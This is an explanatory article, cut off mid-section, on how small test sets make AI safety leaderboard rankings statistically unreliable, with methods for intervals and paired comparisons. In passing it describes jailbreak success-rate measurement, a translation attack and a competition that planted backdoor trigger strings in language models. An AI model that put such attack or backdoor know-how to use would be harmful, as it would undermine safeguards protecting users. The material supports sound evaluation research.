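# Statistical noise in small-test-set leaderboards for AI safety benchmarks and competitions

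## What a leaderboard score measures and why safety test sets are small

A leaderboard is a table that ranks AI systems by the single score each gets on a shared set of test examples. In AI safety, the entries may be language models that should refuse harmful requests, attacks that try to make a model comply anyway, or detectors that flag harmful or deceptive text, as in Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 lie-detection competition. A benchmark is a standing set of examples with a scoring rule that anyone can apply. A competition adds a deadline and usually a prize.

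*SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) contains 100 short requests that almost no chatbot should fulfil, such as a demand for a working phishing email. Three trained annotators marked every answer from 15 models as safe or unsafe. Each request and its correct outcome (here, a safe answer) make up one example, or item. A model's score is its percentage of unsafe answers, and its rank is its place in the list of models sorted by score.

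Those 100 requests matter because they stand in for all the requests of that kind that somebody might send. A system's true score is the score it would get on unlimited examples of that kind, and the measured score is only an estimate of it. If the same people had written another hundred requests to the same brief, every model's score would probably have moved a little, and two models with nearly equal scores might have changed places.

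### From outcomes to a score

A detector that answers yes or no can be right in two ways and wrong in two. A true positive (TP) is a harmful text that it flags, and a false positive (FP) is a harmless text that it flags. A false negative (FN) is a harmful text that it misses, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless text that it lets through. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of harmful texts that it catches, TP / (TP + FN). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either of them is low:

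F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

*RedDebate* (2025), for instance, compared LlamaGuard, Meta's model for flagging unsafe text, with human labels on 315 dialogue samples. LlamaGuard had a precision of 90% and a recall of 94%, for an F1 of 92%.

That formula does not include true negatives, so F1 gives no direct credit for harmless text that the detector correctly leaves unflagged. Balanced accuracy does give credit for it, because it averages the accuracy on positive examples and the accuracy on negative examples. Suppose a test set has 10 harmful and 90 harmless texts, and a detector never flags anything. Its plain accuracy is 90%, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%, the average of 0% and 100%.

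Many detectors output a suspicion score and let the user choose the cut-off. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) suits such detectors. It is the probability that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. For example, two positives with scores 0.9 and 0.4 and three negatives with scores 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 form six pairs. The first positive scores above all three negatives, while the second scores above one, ties with one and scores below one. The AUROC is therefore 4.5 / 6 = 0.75.

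The usual measure for attacks is the attack success rate, which *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines as the percentage of test cases that elicit the targeted harmful behaviour from a model. This rate depends on the number of tries allowed and on the judge, the model or person who decides whether an output counts as harmful, deceptive or correct. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attack with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds on about 60% of requests if it gets 90 independent attempts at each. In the same paper's experiments, attacks that translate a request into a rare language scored 96.0% when success meant only the absence of stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were.

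### What one example is worth

A detector tested on 100 examples, 50 of them positive, might catch 40 positives, miss 10 and raise 10 false alarms. Its F1 would be 80 / (80 + 10 + 10) = 0.800, and changing any one answer would change that score.

| | TP | FP | FN | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.800 | 0.80 |
| One missed positive corrected | 41 | 10 | 9 | 0.812 | 0.81 |
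| One false alarm removed | 40 | 9 | 10 | 0.808 | 0.81 |
| Both changes | 41 | 9 | 9 | 0.820 | 0.82 |

A gap of 0.01 between two entries on such a leaderboard therefore amounts to about one test example. Leaderboards often print three decimals, which makes the gap look more precisely measured than it is.

How much one example changes the score depends on class balance. With 10 positives and 90 negatives, classifying one more positive correctly raises balanced accuracy by 0.05, while classifying one more negative correctly raises it by less than 0.006. A detector with 8 true positives, 2 false positives and 2 false negatives has an F1 of 0.800, and correcting one false negative raises it to 0.857. The total size of a test set can therefore mislead, because when a harm is rare, the ranking depends mostly on the few positive examples.

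### How far a score can stray

The standard error is the typical difference, due to the choice of test examples, between a system's measured score and its true score. For a proportion p correct on n independent examples, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. A system that gets 80 of 100 examples right has a standard error of 0.04, or four examples, while the top two systems on the leaderboard may differ by only one.

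A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over repeated test sets, it contains the true score 95% of the time. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) give the example of an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts. The measured rate is 50%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points and a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%.

A p-value concerns a difference between systems. It is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two true scores were equal, and by convention researchers call a gap significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Beyer and colleagues compared two models on the harmless half of XSTest, a set in which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) collected 250 safe prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. OpenAI's o1 handled about 232 of the 250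 correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 222, counts that they read off a published chart. The p-value is about 0.12. Two equally good models would show a gap of ten prompts or more about one time in eight. (The calculation treats the models as if they had answered separate prompts. A paired comparison, which goes example by example, can give a different answer.)

All three quantities assume that the examples are roughly a random draw from the population. Safety prompts rarely are, because researchers pick them by hand, and Beyer and colleagues expect the uncertainty about real-world behaviour to be considerably larger than their interval. The problem also affects leaderboards for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) examined public results for agents and concluded that close ranks often do not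 support calling one system better than its neighbour.

### Public and private examples

Organisers usually give participants some examples for development and keep others hidden so that nobody can tune a system to them. The public leaderboard is the ranking that participants see during a competition. The private leaderboard, which is computed on hidden examples, decides the result.

A contest on hidden backdoors split its data in the usual way. Rando, Croce and colleagues (*Competition Report*, 2024) planted in each of five language models a secret string that made the model comply with harmful requests, and asked teams to find the strings. They released 42,000 training entries and 500 validation entries, and kept 2,300 for the final score.

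Benchmarks can split their data too. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) divides 440 malicious tasks for agents into 44 for validation, 264 for a public test set and 132 for a private one. The two test sets can rank models with similar scores differently. With no attack applied, Claude 3 Haiku has a lower harm score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the public tasks (11.1% against 13.5%) but a slightly higher one on the private tasks (12.8% against 12.0%).

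### How large the sets are

Beyer and colleagues say jailbreak datasets usually contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts. Several of these sets from 2024 were still current in 2026. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench as a standardised framework for the field. JailbreakBench (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), which was released with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless counterparts, is one of the corpora in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026). The jailbreak study by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tests only 50 requests and takes its grading criteria from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) uses an adapted version of AgentHarm with 176 cases. These are 44 scenarios in four wordings each, so they provide less information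 than 176 unrelated tasks would.

Competition test sets are usually no larger. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 54 teams altered camera images and questions to make driving assistants answer wrongly. Each phase used 200 traffic scenes. *Bridging LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning in Educational QA Systems* (Nguyen, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest outside safety, for systems that answer questions about university rules. It ranked them on 50 private cases per phase.

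| Benchmark or competition | Test examples | Most that one example can move the score | Margin at or near the top | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 1 point | Two models at 0% unsafe, two at 1%, one at 2% | Vidgen and colleagues |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful, 100 harmless | 1 point | No single winner; separate entries by attack, model and defence | Chao and colleagues |
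| XSTest | 250 safe, 200 unsafe | 0.4 points on the safe prompts | 4 points between o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Beyer and colleagues |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.3 points | 8.6 points between the same two models by automatic judge, 2 by human labels | Beyer and colleagues |
| AgentHarm | 264 public, 132 private | 0.4 points public, 0.8 private | 1.2 points between the two lowest harm scores (public, no attack) | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
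| HarmBench | 410, plus 100 for validation | 0.2 points | No single winner; 18 attacks against 33 models and defences | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Backdoor competition, 2024 | 2,300 private | 1/2,300 of each model's average | 3.7 between first (−33.4) and second (−29.7); lower is better | Rando and colleagues |
| IJCNN 2025 XAI challenge (not a safety contest) | 50 private per phase | 0.42 in phase 1, 0.36 in phase 2 | 0.06 between first (20.34) and second (20.28) in the selection round | Nguyen, Vo and colleagues |
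| CVPR 2026 AdvML challenge | 200 scenes per phase | 0.5 points | Phase I: 0.42 between first and second, 0.68 between first and third. Phase II: 0.70 between first and second | Zhang and colleagues |

The gap between the top two teams in the XAI challenge was equivalent to about a seventh of one phase-1 case. In the driving contest, 0.68 points separated first from third. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of intense competition, but it may equally be that the test was too imprecise to distinguish the three teams. That depends largely on how much scores vary from scene to scene. If scene scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, each team's average would have a standard error of 1.4 points, twice the gap, although some of that error would cancel when comparing teams because they all attacked the same scenes.

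The backdoor competition had a clear winner and a large test set of 2,300 questions, but those questions measure how well a string works on a given model, and there were only five models. The runner-up beat the third-placed team by 9.2, and 7.6 of that came from a single model on which the third team's string failed. The result is firm for those five backdoors, but five is a small sample for judging which method would find the next one.

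### Why the sets stay small

Human labels cost money, and the total grows with the number of systems tested. Souly and colleagues spent their labelling budget of $2,500 on 1,361 responses with five labellers each, or about $1.84 per response. Vidgen and colleagues tested 15 models in two set-ups with three annotators, so each request they added to the set required 90 more human judgements. They call the process "labour-intensive and expensive". Automatic judges have made grading much cheaper. The one Souly and colleagues built can grade a dozen attacks on all 313 prompts for less than a dollar, but it introduces errors of its own, as the StrongREJECT row in the table suggests.

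Writing good requests was harder to automate when researchers built these sets, and may still be. AdvBench, an older set of 520 prompts generated by a language model, contains 24 requests for bomb-making instructions. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried generating tasks with language models, found the results unrealistic, and instead wrote every task by hand and had a second person review it. Souly and colleagues kept only prompts that the major providers' models refused and that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less. The second condition makes answers easy to check and ensures that publishing them reveals nothing dangerous. Larger sets exist, but Beyer and colleagues note that one with 1,920 prompts is highly repetitive and that another, with 3,528, includes requests that some developers permit.

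Agent tasks need more than a sentence of text. AgentHarm required 104 working imitation tools, plus a grading function for each task. Running it cost only one to four dollars for GPT-4o in 2024, so most of the expense is in building it. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, earlier single-domain agent benchmarks had 10 to 30 tasks. Automated attacks, by contrast, take a lot of computation to run. GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to append to a request, needs 256,000 forward passes through the network per prompt by default. Researchers therefore test on part of a dataset, and Beyer and colleagues found published evaluations on subsets of 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts.

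Keeping some examples secret protects the score but splits an already small test set into smaller ones. Once examples are public, they can end up in training data, and a model may then do well on them without being any safer. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore withheld 30% of their tasks and never sent them to a public model service. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a benchmark of 4,700 successful attacks on agents, covering 44 target behaviours, that its creators intend to keep as a private leaderboard.

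Small test sets can be enough for some purposes. Beyer and colleagues, who want larger ones, acknowledge that a small sample can establish a large difference, and that 100 well-chosen questions can approximate a model's result on a general-knowledge exam of more than 15,000, although someone had to write the full exam first. In SimpleSafetyTests, which has 100 requests, the worst of the 15 models gave 69 unsafe answers without a safety prompt and the best gave none, a difference large enough for a test of that size to detect. The test is too small only for separating models with similar results, such as the four that gave none or one.

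## Putting a confidence interval on a single score

Two of the 15 models in SimpleSafetyTests gave no unsafe answers to its 100 requests. For these models, the textbook 95% confidence interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, contains only zero. The same formula gives intervals that are somewhat too narrow for F1 on a small test set and can extend above 1 for a high AUROC. Better methods exist for each metric, and most take a line or two of code. They all assume independent examples with correct labels, so related examples and judge errors make the real uncertainty larger than any interval below.

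### Accuracy and attack success rate

A detector's measured accuracy and an attack's measured success rate are both proportions, p = k/n, where k is the number of successes in n examples. Here are four 95% intervals for a detector that classifies 80 of 100 texts correctly and for an attack that fails on all 100 requests.

| Method | 80 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.722 to 0.878 | 0 to 0 |
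| Wilson | 0.711 to 0.867 | 0 to 0.037 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.708 to 0.873 | 0 to 0.036 |
| Beta posterior | 0.711 to 0.866 | 0.0003 to 0.036 |

The normal approximation, or Wald interval, is p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent outcomes roughly follows a bell curve. The multiplier is 1.96 because 95% of a bell curve lies within that many standard deviations of its centre. The formula's weakness is that it calculates the standard error as if the measured rate, p, were the true rate.

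Wilson's interval avoids that. It collects every true rate from which a measured 0.80 would be at most 1.96 standard errors away, and it works out the standard error afresh for each candidate. If the true rate were 0.711, the standard error would be 0.045, and 0.711 + 1.96 × 0.045 is almost exactly 0.80. If the true rate were 0.867, the standard error would be only 0.034, and 0.867 − 1.96 × 0.034 is again 0.80. The interval therefore reaches further down than up. With z = 1.96, the formula is

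(p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) ± z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

Agresti and Coull's shortcut closely approximates the 95% Wilson interval. It adds two successes and two failures to the results, then applies the normal-approximation formula. A score of 80 out of 100 becomes 82 out of 104, which gives an interval from 0.710 to 0.867.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the true rate at which 80 or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which 80 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. This method guarantees that at least 95% of such intervals contain the true rate, but they are usually wider than necessary.

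The last row is a Bayesian interval. It starts from a prior that treats all true rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely and updates it on the data, which gives a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, here Beta(81, 21). The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of that distribution. Strictly, this is a credible interval, meaning that, given the prior, the true rate lies inside it with 95% probability. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend either this or Wilson's interval for small test sets. SciPy, a standard Python library, has the functions needed to compute these intervals.

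The same methods work for recall and precision, but with a different n. For recall, n is the number of actual positives, and for precision it is the number of texts the classifier flagged (Anglin, 2026, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*). A detector that catches 40 of 50 harmful texts has a Wilson interval for recall from 0.67 to 0.89, regardless of how many harmless texts the test set contains. According to Anglin's tables, estimating a recall of 0.80 to within 0.05 either way takes about 245 positives, which means labelling about 2,450 texts if a tenth of them are harmful.

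Balanced accuracy averages two proportions, so its standard error combines two. With accuracy r on n₊ positives and s on n₋ negatives, it is

½ √(r(1 − r)/n₊ + s(1 − s)/n₋)

If a model scores 80% on both classes, the standard error of its balanced accuracy is 0.040 with 50 positives and 50 negatives, but 0.067 with 10 positives and 90 negatives. With so few positives, a safer way to get an interval is to draw a few thousand values from each class's Beta distribution, average them in pairs, one from each class, and take the middle 95%. Bowyer and colleagues use the same sampling approach to get an interval for the difference between two models.

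### No successes in a hundred

Safety scores are often close to 0% or 100%, because a good defence stops nearly every attack. At p = 0, the term p(1 − p) is zero, so the normal interval shrinks to a point. The bootstrap, another popular method, has the same problem. It draws many new samples of the same size from the observed outcomes, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting scores. If all 100 outcomes are failures, every resample also contains only failures, so the interval is again a point. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that intervals from Student's t-distribution also collapse to [0, 0], and that such an interval is correct only if the true value is zero.

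If the true success rate is q, the chance of no successes in 100 independent tries is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives the exact upper limit, q = 1 − 0.025^(1/100) = 0.036. An attack that never worked in 100 tries could still have a true success rate of 3.6% on requests of that kind. A developer who only wants an upper bound can put the whole 5% on one side, which lowers the limit to 3.0%. The "rule of three" approximates this lower limit as 3/n, and anyone quoting it should say that the bound is one-sided.

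In SimpleSafetyTests, the two models with no unsafe answers have an interval from 0 to 3.6%, and the two with one unsafe answer have a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.03% to 5.4%. To bring the two-sided upper limit below 1%, a model would have to answer 368 requests without an unsafe answer. Even then, the limit would apply only to the kinds of request and attack in the test.

Agents that operate a computer produce many results at the edges as well, since they tend to manage a given task nearly always or hardly ever. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated such agents with success rates modelled on real evaluations, and found that Wilson intervals kept close to 95% coverage even with a single run per configuration. (Coverage is the share of repeated test sets on which an interval contains the true score.)

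### F1 and the delta method

True positives appear in both the numerator and the denominator of F1, so the formulas for proportions don't apply directly. The delta method instead approximates F1 as a linear function near its measured value.

Let a, b and c be the shares of true positives, false positives and false negatives among all n texts, and let D = 2a + b + c. Then F = 2a/D. A small change in each share moves F at these rates:

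- for true positives, 2(1 − F)/D
- for false positives and for false negatives, −F/D
- for true negatives, 0

Give every text the rate of its own cell. The variance of F is then approximately the variance of these rates across texts, divided by n. Their average is zero: the true positives contribute a × 2(1 − F)/D = F(1 − F), and the errors contribute −(b + c) × F/D = −(1 − F)F. The variance is therefore just the average squared rate:

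4a(1 − F)²/D² + (b + c)F²/D² = [2F(1 − F)² + F²(1 − F)]/D = F(1 − F)(2 − F)/D

Dividing by n, and using nD = 2TP + FP + FN, gives

Var(F1) ≈ F(1 − F)(2 − F) / (2TP + FP + FN)

The detector from the previous section, with 40 true positives, 10 false positives and 10 false negatives, has F = 0.80 and a denominator of 100. Its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 1.2 / 100 = 0.00192, so the standard error is 0.044 and the 95% interval is 0.80 ± 0.086. A gap of 0.01 on the leaderboard is less than a quarter of this standard error.

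Now suppose only 20 of the 100 texts are harmful, and the detector has 16 true positives, 4 false positives and 4 false negatives. F1 is still 0.80, but the denominator drops to 40, so the standard error rises to 0.069 and the half-width to 0.136. Adding a thousand easy harmless texts would not narrow the interval, because F1 ignores true negatives.

Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, tested the delta-method interval on this kind of detector, with half the texts positive and both precision and recall at 80%. Across a million simulated test sets of each size, the interval contained the true F1 94.1% of the time with 100 texts, 92.5% with 50 and 90.5% with 25. With 25 texts, it also extended outside the range from 0 to 1 in 23% of the test sets.

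Their remedy, which needs only a calculator, is to put a Wilson interval on J = TP / (TP + FP + FN), an ordinary proportion, and convert both ends to F1 using F1 = 2J/(1 + J). In the running example, J is 40/60, its Wilson interval is 0.541 to 0.773, and the interval for F1 is 0.70 to 0.87. In the simulations, this method's coverage stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 95% at all three sizes.

The Bayesian alternative works from the four confusion counts. Bowyer and colleagues start from a uniform prior over the four shares, which leads to a Dirichlet distribution (the extension of the Beta distribution to more than two categories) with parameters TP + 1, FP + 1, FN + 1 and TN + 1. The procedure has three steps:

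1. Draw 2,000 sets of four shares, here from Dirichlet(41, 11, 11, 41).
2. Compute F1 for each set.
3. Report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

| 95% interval for an F1 of 0.80 | 50 positives in 100 | 20 positives in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Delta method | 0.71 to 0.89 | 0.66 to 0.94 |
| Wilson interval on J, converted | 0.70 to 0.87 | 0.64 to 0.90 |
| Dirichlet posterior | 0.69 to 0.87 | 0.61 to 0.89 |

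With 20 positives, the choice of method affects the interval. The uniform prior adds one imaginary text to each cell, which adds two imaginary errors to the eight real ones and shifts the interval downwards. This is a reason to name the method next to the interval.

All three methods let the number of positives vary from one test set to the next, but competition organisers often fix it, for instance at 50 of 100. Hsu, Liu and Shyr (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, built an interval for that design. In the running example, fixing the positives at 50 makes little difference: a delta-method calculation gives a standard error of 0.041 instead of 0.044. The gain is larger for safety detectors that flag generously to avoid missing anything. For a classifier of this kind, which catches 90% of positives but is right in only 60% of its flags, with 40 positives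 in 100, the older intervals were on average 0.195 to 0.209 wide and contained the true F1 about 99% of the time, against a target of 95%. The new interval was 0.148 wide and contained the true F1 95.1% of the time.

The Python library confidenceinterval implements a delta-method interval for F1, so users don't have to program the formula themselves. *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* used it for software that sorts research abstracts.

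### What changes for macro-F1

A detector can sort texts into several classes, such as harmless, borderline and harmful. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, each computed with that class as the positive one. Micro-F1 pools the counts from all classes and computes a single F1 from the totals. When every text has exactly one label, micro-F1 equals accuracy, so the intervals for proportions apply.

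*Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores* (Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) derives the delta-method variance for both scores. In its worked example, a classifier sorts 100 cases into classes of 7, 74 and 19, with F1 scores of 0.31, 0.93 and 0.83. Micro-F1 is 0.87, with an interval from 0.804 to 0.936. Macro-F1 is 0.69, with an interval from 0.562 to 0.817. The macro-F1 interval is almost twice as wide because the class with only seven cases has a third of the weight in the average.

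The variance for this interval has to come from the full table of true against predicted classes, not from combining the variances of the class scores as if they were independent. A harmful text that the detector labels borderline is a false negative for one class and a false positive for the other, so the scores move together. Takahashi and colleagues supply code for the calculation, but their interval is too narrow on small, unbalanced sets. In a simulation where one class made up 80% of cases, coverage was 91.4% with 100 cases and 79.0% with 25.

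The Dirichlet method extends to several classes by drawing all the cells of the table at once. A prior of one imaginary text per cell adds nine texts for three classes. With ten classes it adds a hundred, as many as the real examples, so a smaller amount per cell is more sensible.

A leaderboard should also specify which macro-F1 it uses. Some researchers average precision and recall over the classes, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. In the example above, this gives 0.691 instead of 0.689. In one of the simulated populations, the two definitions gave 0.55 and 0.44.

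### AUROC

With 50 positives and 50 negatives, AUROC rests on 2,500 pairs, but these are far from 2,500 independent observations, since one oddly low-scoring positive spoils up to 50 pairs at once. Hanley and McNeil published a standard error in 1982 that allows for this. It needs only the AUROC itself, A, and the numbers of positives and negatives. In the form that *A comparison of per sample global scaling and per gene normalization methods*, a study of gene-expression data, uses, it is

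SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊ × n₋)

with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ estimates the chance that two random positives both outscore the same negative, and Q₂ the chance that one positive outscores two random negatives.

For an AUROC of 0.93 with 50 positives and 50 negatives, Q₁ is 0.869, Q₂ is 0.896 and A² is 0.865. The three terms in the brackets are 0.065, 0.209 and 1.537. Their sum divided by 2,500 is 0.00072, which gives a standard error of 0.027. The normal interval is 0.93 ± 0.053, or 0.877 to 0.983. With 10 positives and 90 negatives, the standard error roughly doubles to 0.057, and the upper limit is 1.04, above the maximum possible AUROC of 1.

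The formulas for Q₁ and Q₂ assume a particular shape for the two distributions of suspicion scores. DeLong's method does not need that assumption because it uses the actual scores. For each positive, it computes the share of negatives that score lower, and for each negative, the share of positives that score higher. The squared standard error is the variance of the first set of shares divided by n₊, plus the variance of the second set divided by n₋. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* describes how to extend this calculation to two detectors on one test set, and notes that the calculation also relies on a normal approximation.

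The Hanley-McNeil formula and DeLong's method usually agree. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared them on forty sets of results from a program that predicts which molecules bind to a protein. The match was close, and the two largest disagreements came from the sets with the fewest positives, eight and sixteen. Leaderboard readers can therefore apply the Hanley-McNeil formula to a published AUROC without access to the underlying scores. Organisers have the scores and may as well use DeLong's method.

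With either standard error, the normal interval is still unreliable when the AUROC is near 1. *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve* reports that with 40 cases and a true AUROC of 0.9, three common intervals covered the true value only 88% to 90% of the time, while an interval calculated on a transformed scale covered it roughly 95% of the time. The usual transformation is the log-odds, ln(A/(1 − A)), on which the standard error becomes SE/(A(1 − A)). The interval is the log-odds plus or minus 1.96 of these standard errors, converted back to the AUROC scale. For the AUROC of 0.93, this gives 0.855 to 0.968 with balanced classes and 0.71 to 0.99 with 10 positives. However, if a detector separates the classes perfectly, both formulas give a standard error of zero, as happens with 0 successes in 100.

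### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer and colleagues tested the main methods by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates at random from between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 test sets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then counted how often each interval contained the true rate, at nominal levels from 80% to 99.5%. With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The shortfall was larger for smaller test sets, and the bootstrap also fell short, even with 10,000 resamples. Wilson intervals and Beta posteriors stayed close to the nominal level throughout. For F1, the Dirichlet posterior also stayed close, while bootstrap intervals again contained the true value too rarely.

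The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method because the simulated rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. When the two match, a correctly computed posterior is guaranteed to have the right average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with rates from other distributions. The Bayesian intervals were too wide on the smallest sets, but their coverage was generally at least as good as that of the normal-approximation intervals.

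An average over all true rates also hides where the normal interval goes wrong. With 100 examples and a true rate of 80%, the exact coverage is 93.3% for the normal interval and 94.0% for Wilson's, a small difference. At a true rate of 2%, for example of unsafe answers, coverage is 87% for the normal interval and 95% for Wilson's. About 13% of test sets would then yield no unsafe answers, and the normal interval for each of those is 0 to 0.

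The bootstrap fails for much the same reason. It can only resample outcomes already in the test set, so when a test set has unusually few errors, its resamples do too, and the interval is both off target and too narrow. For F1, the number of positives matters more than the total. Anglin simulated classifiers on texts of which 10% were positive. With 30 to 100 texts, or around 3 to 10 positives, bootstrap intervals for F1 rarely reached even 90% coverage. Adding one imaginary text to each of the four confusion counts before resampling raised coverage to about 95% in almost all cases. The uniform Dirichlet prior makes the same adjustment, which is why it also works well.

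The bootstrap works well when the true accuracy is not close to 0 or 1. Engineers at the job-search company Indeed simulated a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.70, and plain bootstrap intervals contained that value 95.2% of the time with 100 inputs. This is consistent with the results of Bowyer and colleagues, whose simulated rates included many close to 0 or 1.

### When the simple interval is enough

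The methods converge as the number of examples grows. For 800 correct answers out of 1,000, the normal interval is 0.775 to 0.825 and Wilson's is 0.774 to 0.824. Lam and colleagues found 94.8% coverage for the delta-method F1 interval at 500 texts. In Indeed's simulations with 200 inputs and five runs of the model on each, the normal interval had 94.7% coverage and the bootstrap 95.2%, at nearly the same width. Indeed's engineers quote a 2024 guide by Miller, who considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. The engineers agree for plain accuracy, but prefer the bootstrap mainly because it carries over to other metrics without a new derivation.

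Normal intervals have other advantages. Readers can compute one at any confidence level from a single published standard error. The method also works for graded scores, such as a harm score between 0 and 1 for each answer, where Wilson's formula does not apply. The 95% interval is then the mean plus or minus 1.96 s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the individual scores.

Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal approximation is usually adequate when its assumptions hold, but they decline to name a sample size at which it becomes safe. They argue that the alternatives are as easy to compute and no worse on large test sets, so nobody needs to decide whether n is large enough. This seems right for safety data, because a large test set can still produce few failures. For a model with 2 unsafe answers in 1,000, the normal interval runs from below zero to 0.5%, while the Wilson interval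 runs from 0.05% to 0.7%. A reader should check the count of the rarer outcome before trusting the normal approximation.

### Error bars without a label

Error bars can mislead even when they are calculated correctly. Many charts show one standard error on either side of the score. Arawjo (2026) argues in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that readers tend to treat such a bar as almost certain to contain the true score, though it does so only about 68% of the time. In his example, GPT-5.5 looks like the clear winner because its bar does not overlap the others. The bars do overlap when he roughly doubles their length to show 95% intervals.

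The developer of the detector with an F1 of 0.80 could truthfully publish "0.80 ± 0.044", where 0.044 is one standard error. A reader who mistakes this for a 95% interval is treating the score as if it came from a test set nearly four times as large.

Publishers often don't say what their error bars show. Arawjo found that the data company Scale AI described the bars on its full leaderboard only as a "range". Anthropic wrote that it had computed its bars by bootstrap sampling within problems, but did not say whether they showed a standard error or a confidence interval, or at what level. The research group Epoch AI labelled its bars as standard errors in only two views of its data. The only report he found with clearly labelled 95% intervals was by METR, which evaluates what AI models can do on their own. Including any error bar is still an improvement on common practice. He notes that only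 16% of 445 papers on AI benchmarks ran a statistical test.

Even proper 95% error bars are easy to misread. Correll and Gleicher showed in 2014 that people judge values inside a bar chart's bar to be more likely than values just above it, and that they treat everything within an error bar as possible and everything outside it as ruled out. People made better judgements when the colour faded out gradually beyond the 95% limits. Overlap is also a poor test of whether two systems differ. If the results are independent, two 95% error bars that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, so scores can differ significantly even when their error bars overlap slightly. A paired comparison is the proper check.

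A leaderboard has room for a full label, such as this one for the running example: "F1 0.80, 95% interval 0.70 to 0.87 (Wilson, converted), 50 positives and 50 negatives."

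## Testing whether one system beats another and how many examples that takes

Comparing two detectors text by text can reveal a significant difference even when their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose a leaderboard based on 100 texts lists two detectors with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.74. Their Wilson intervals, 0.71 to 0.87 and 0.65 to 0.82, overlap so much that each contains the other detector's score. Suppose also that the first detector was right on every text the second got right, and on six more. If the detectors were equally good, each of those six texts would have been just as likely to favour the second, and all six would favour the same detector only once in 32 times. This gives a p-value of 0.031, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

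### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Checking whether two systems' 95% confidence intervals overlap can miss a significant difference, even when the scores come from separate test sets. Two independent intervals of equal width stop overlapping when the gap between the scores reaches 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors of one score. But the standard error of the gap is only √2 times that of one score, so the gap is already significant at 1.96 × √2 ≈ 2.77 standard errors. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* gives an example in which intervals of 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, although the difference has a p-value of 0.03. In the simulations of *Contrasting Diversity Values*, checking 84% intervals for overlap came closest to a proper test at the 5% level. This correction works only for independent samples.

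On a leaderboard the samples are not independent, because every system answers the same examples. A test set with unusually many hard texts lowers both scores and leaves the gap between them much as it was. The interval around each score includes this shared luck, while the gap is largely free of it:

SE²(gap) = SE²(A) + SE²(B) − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B)

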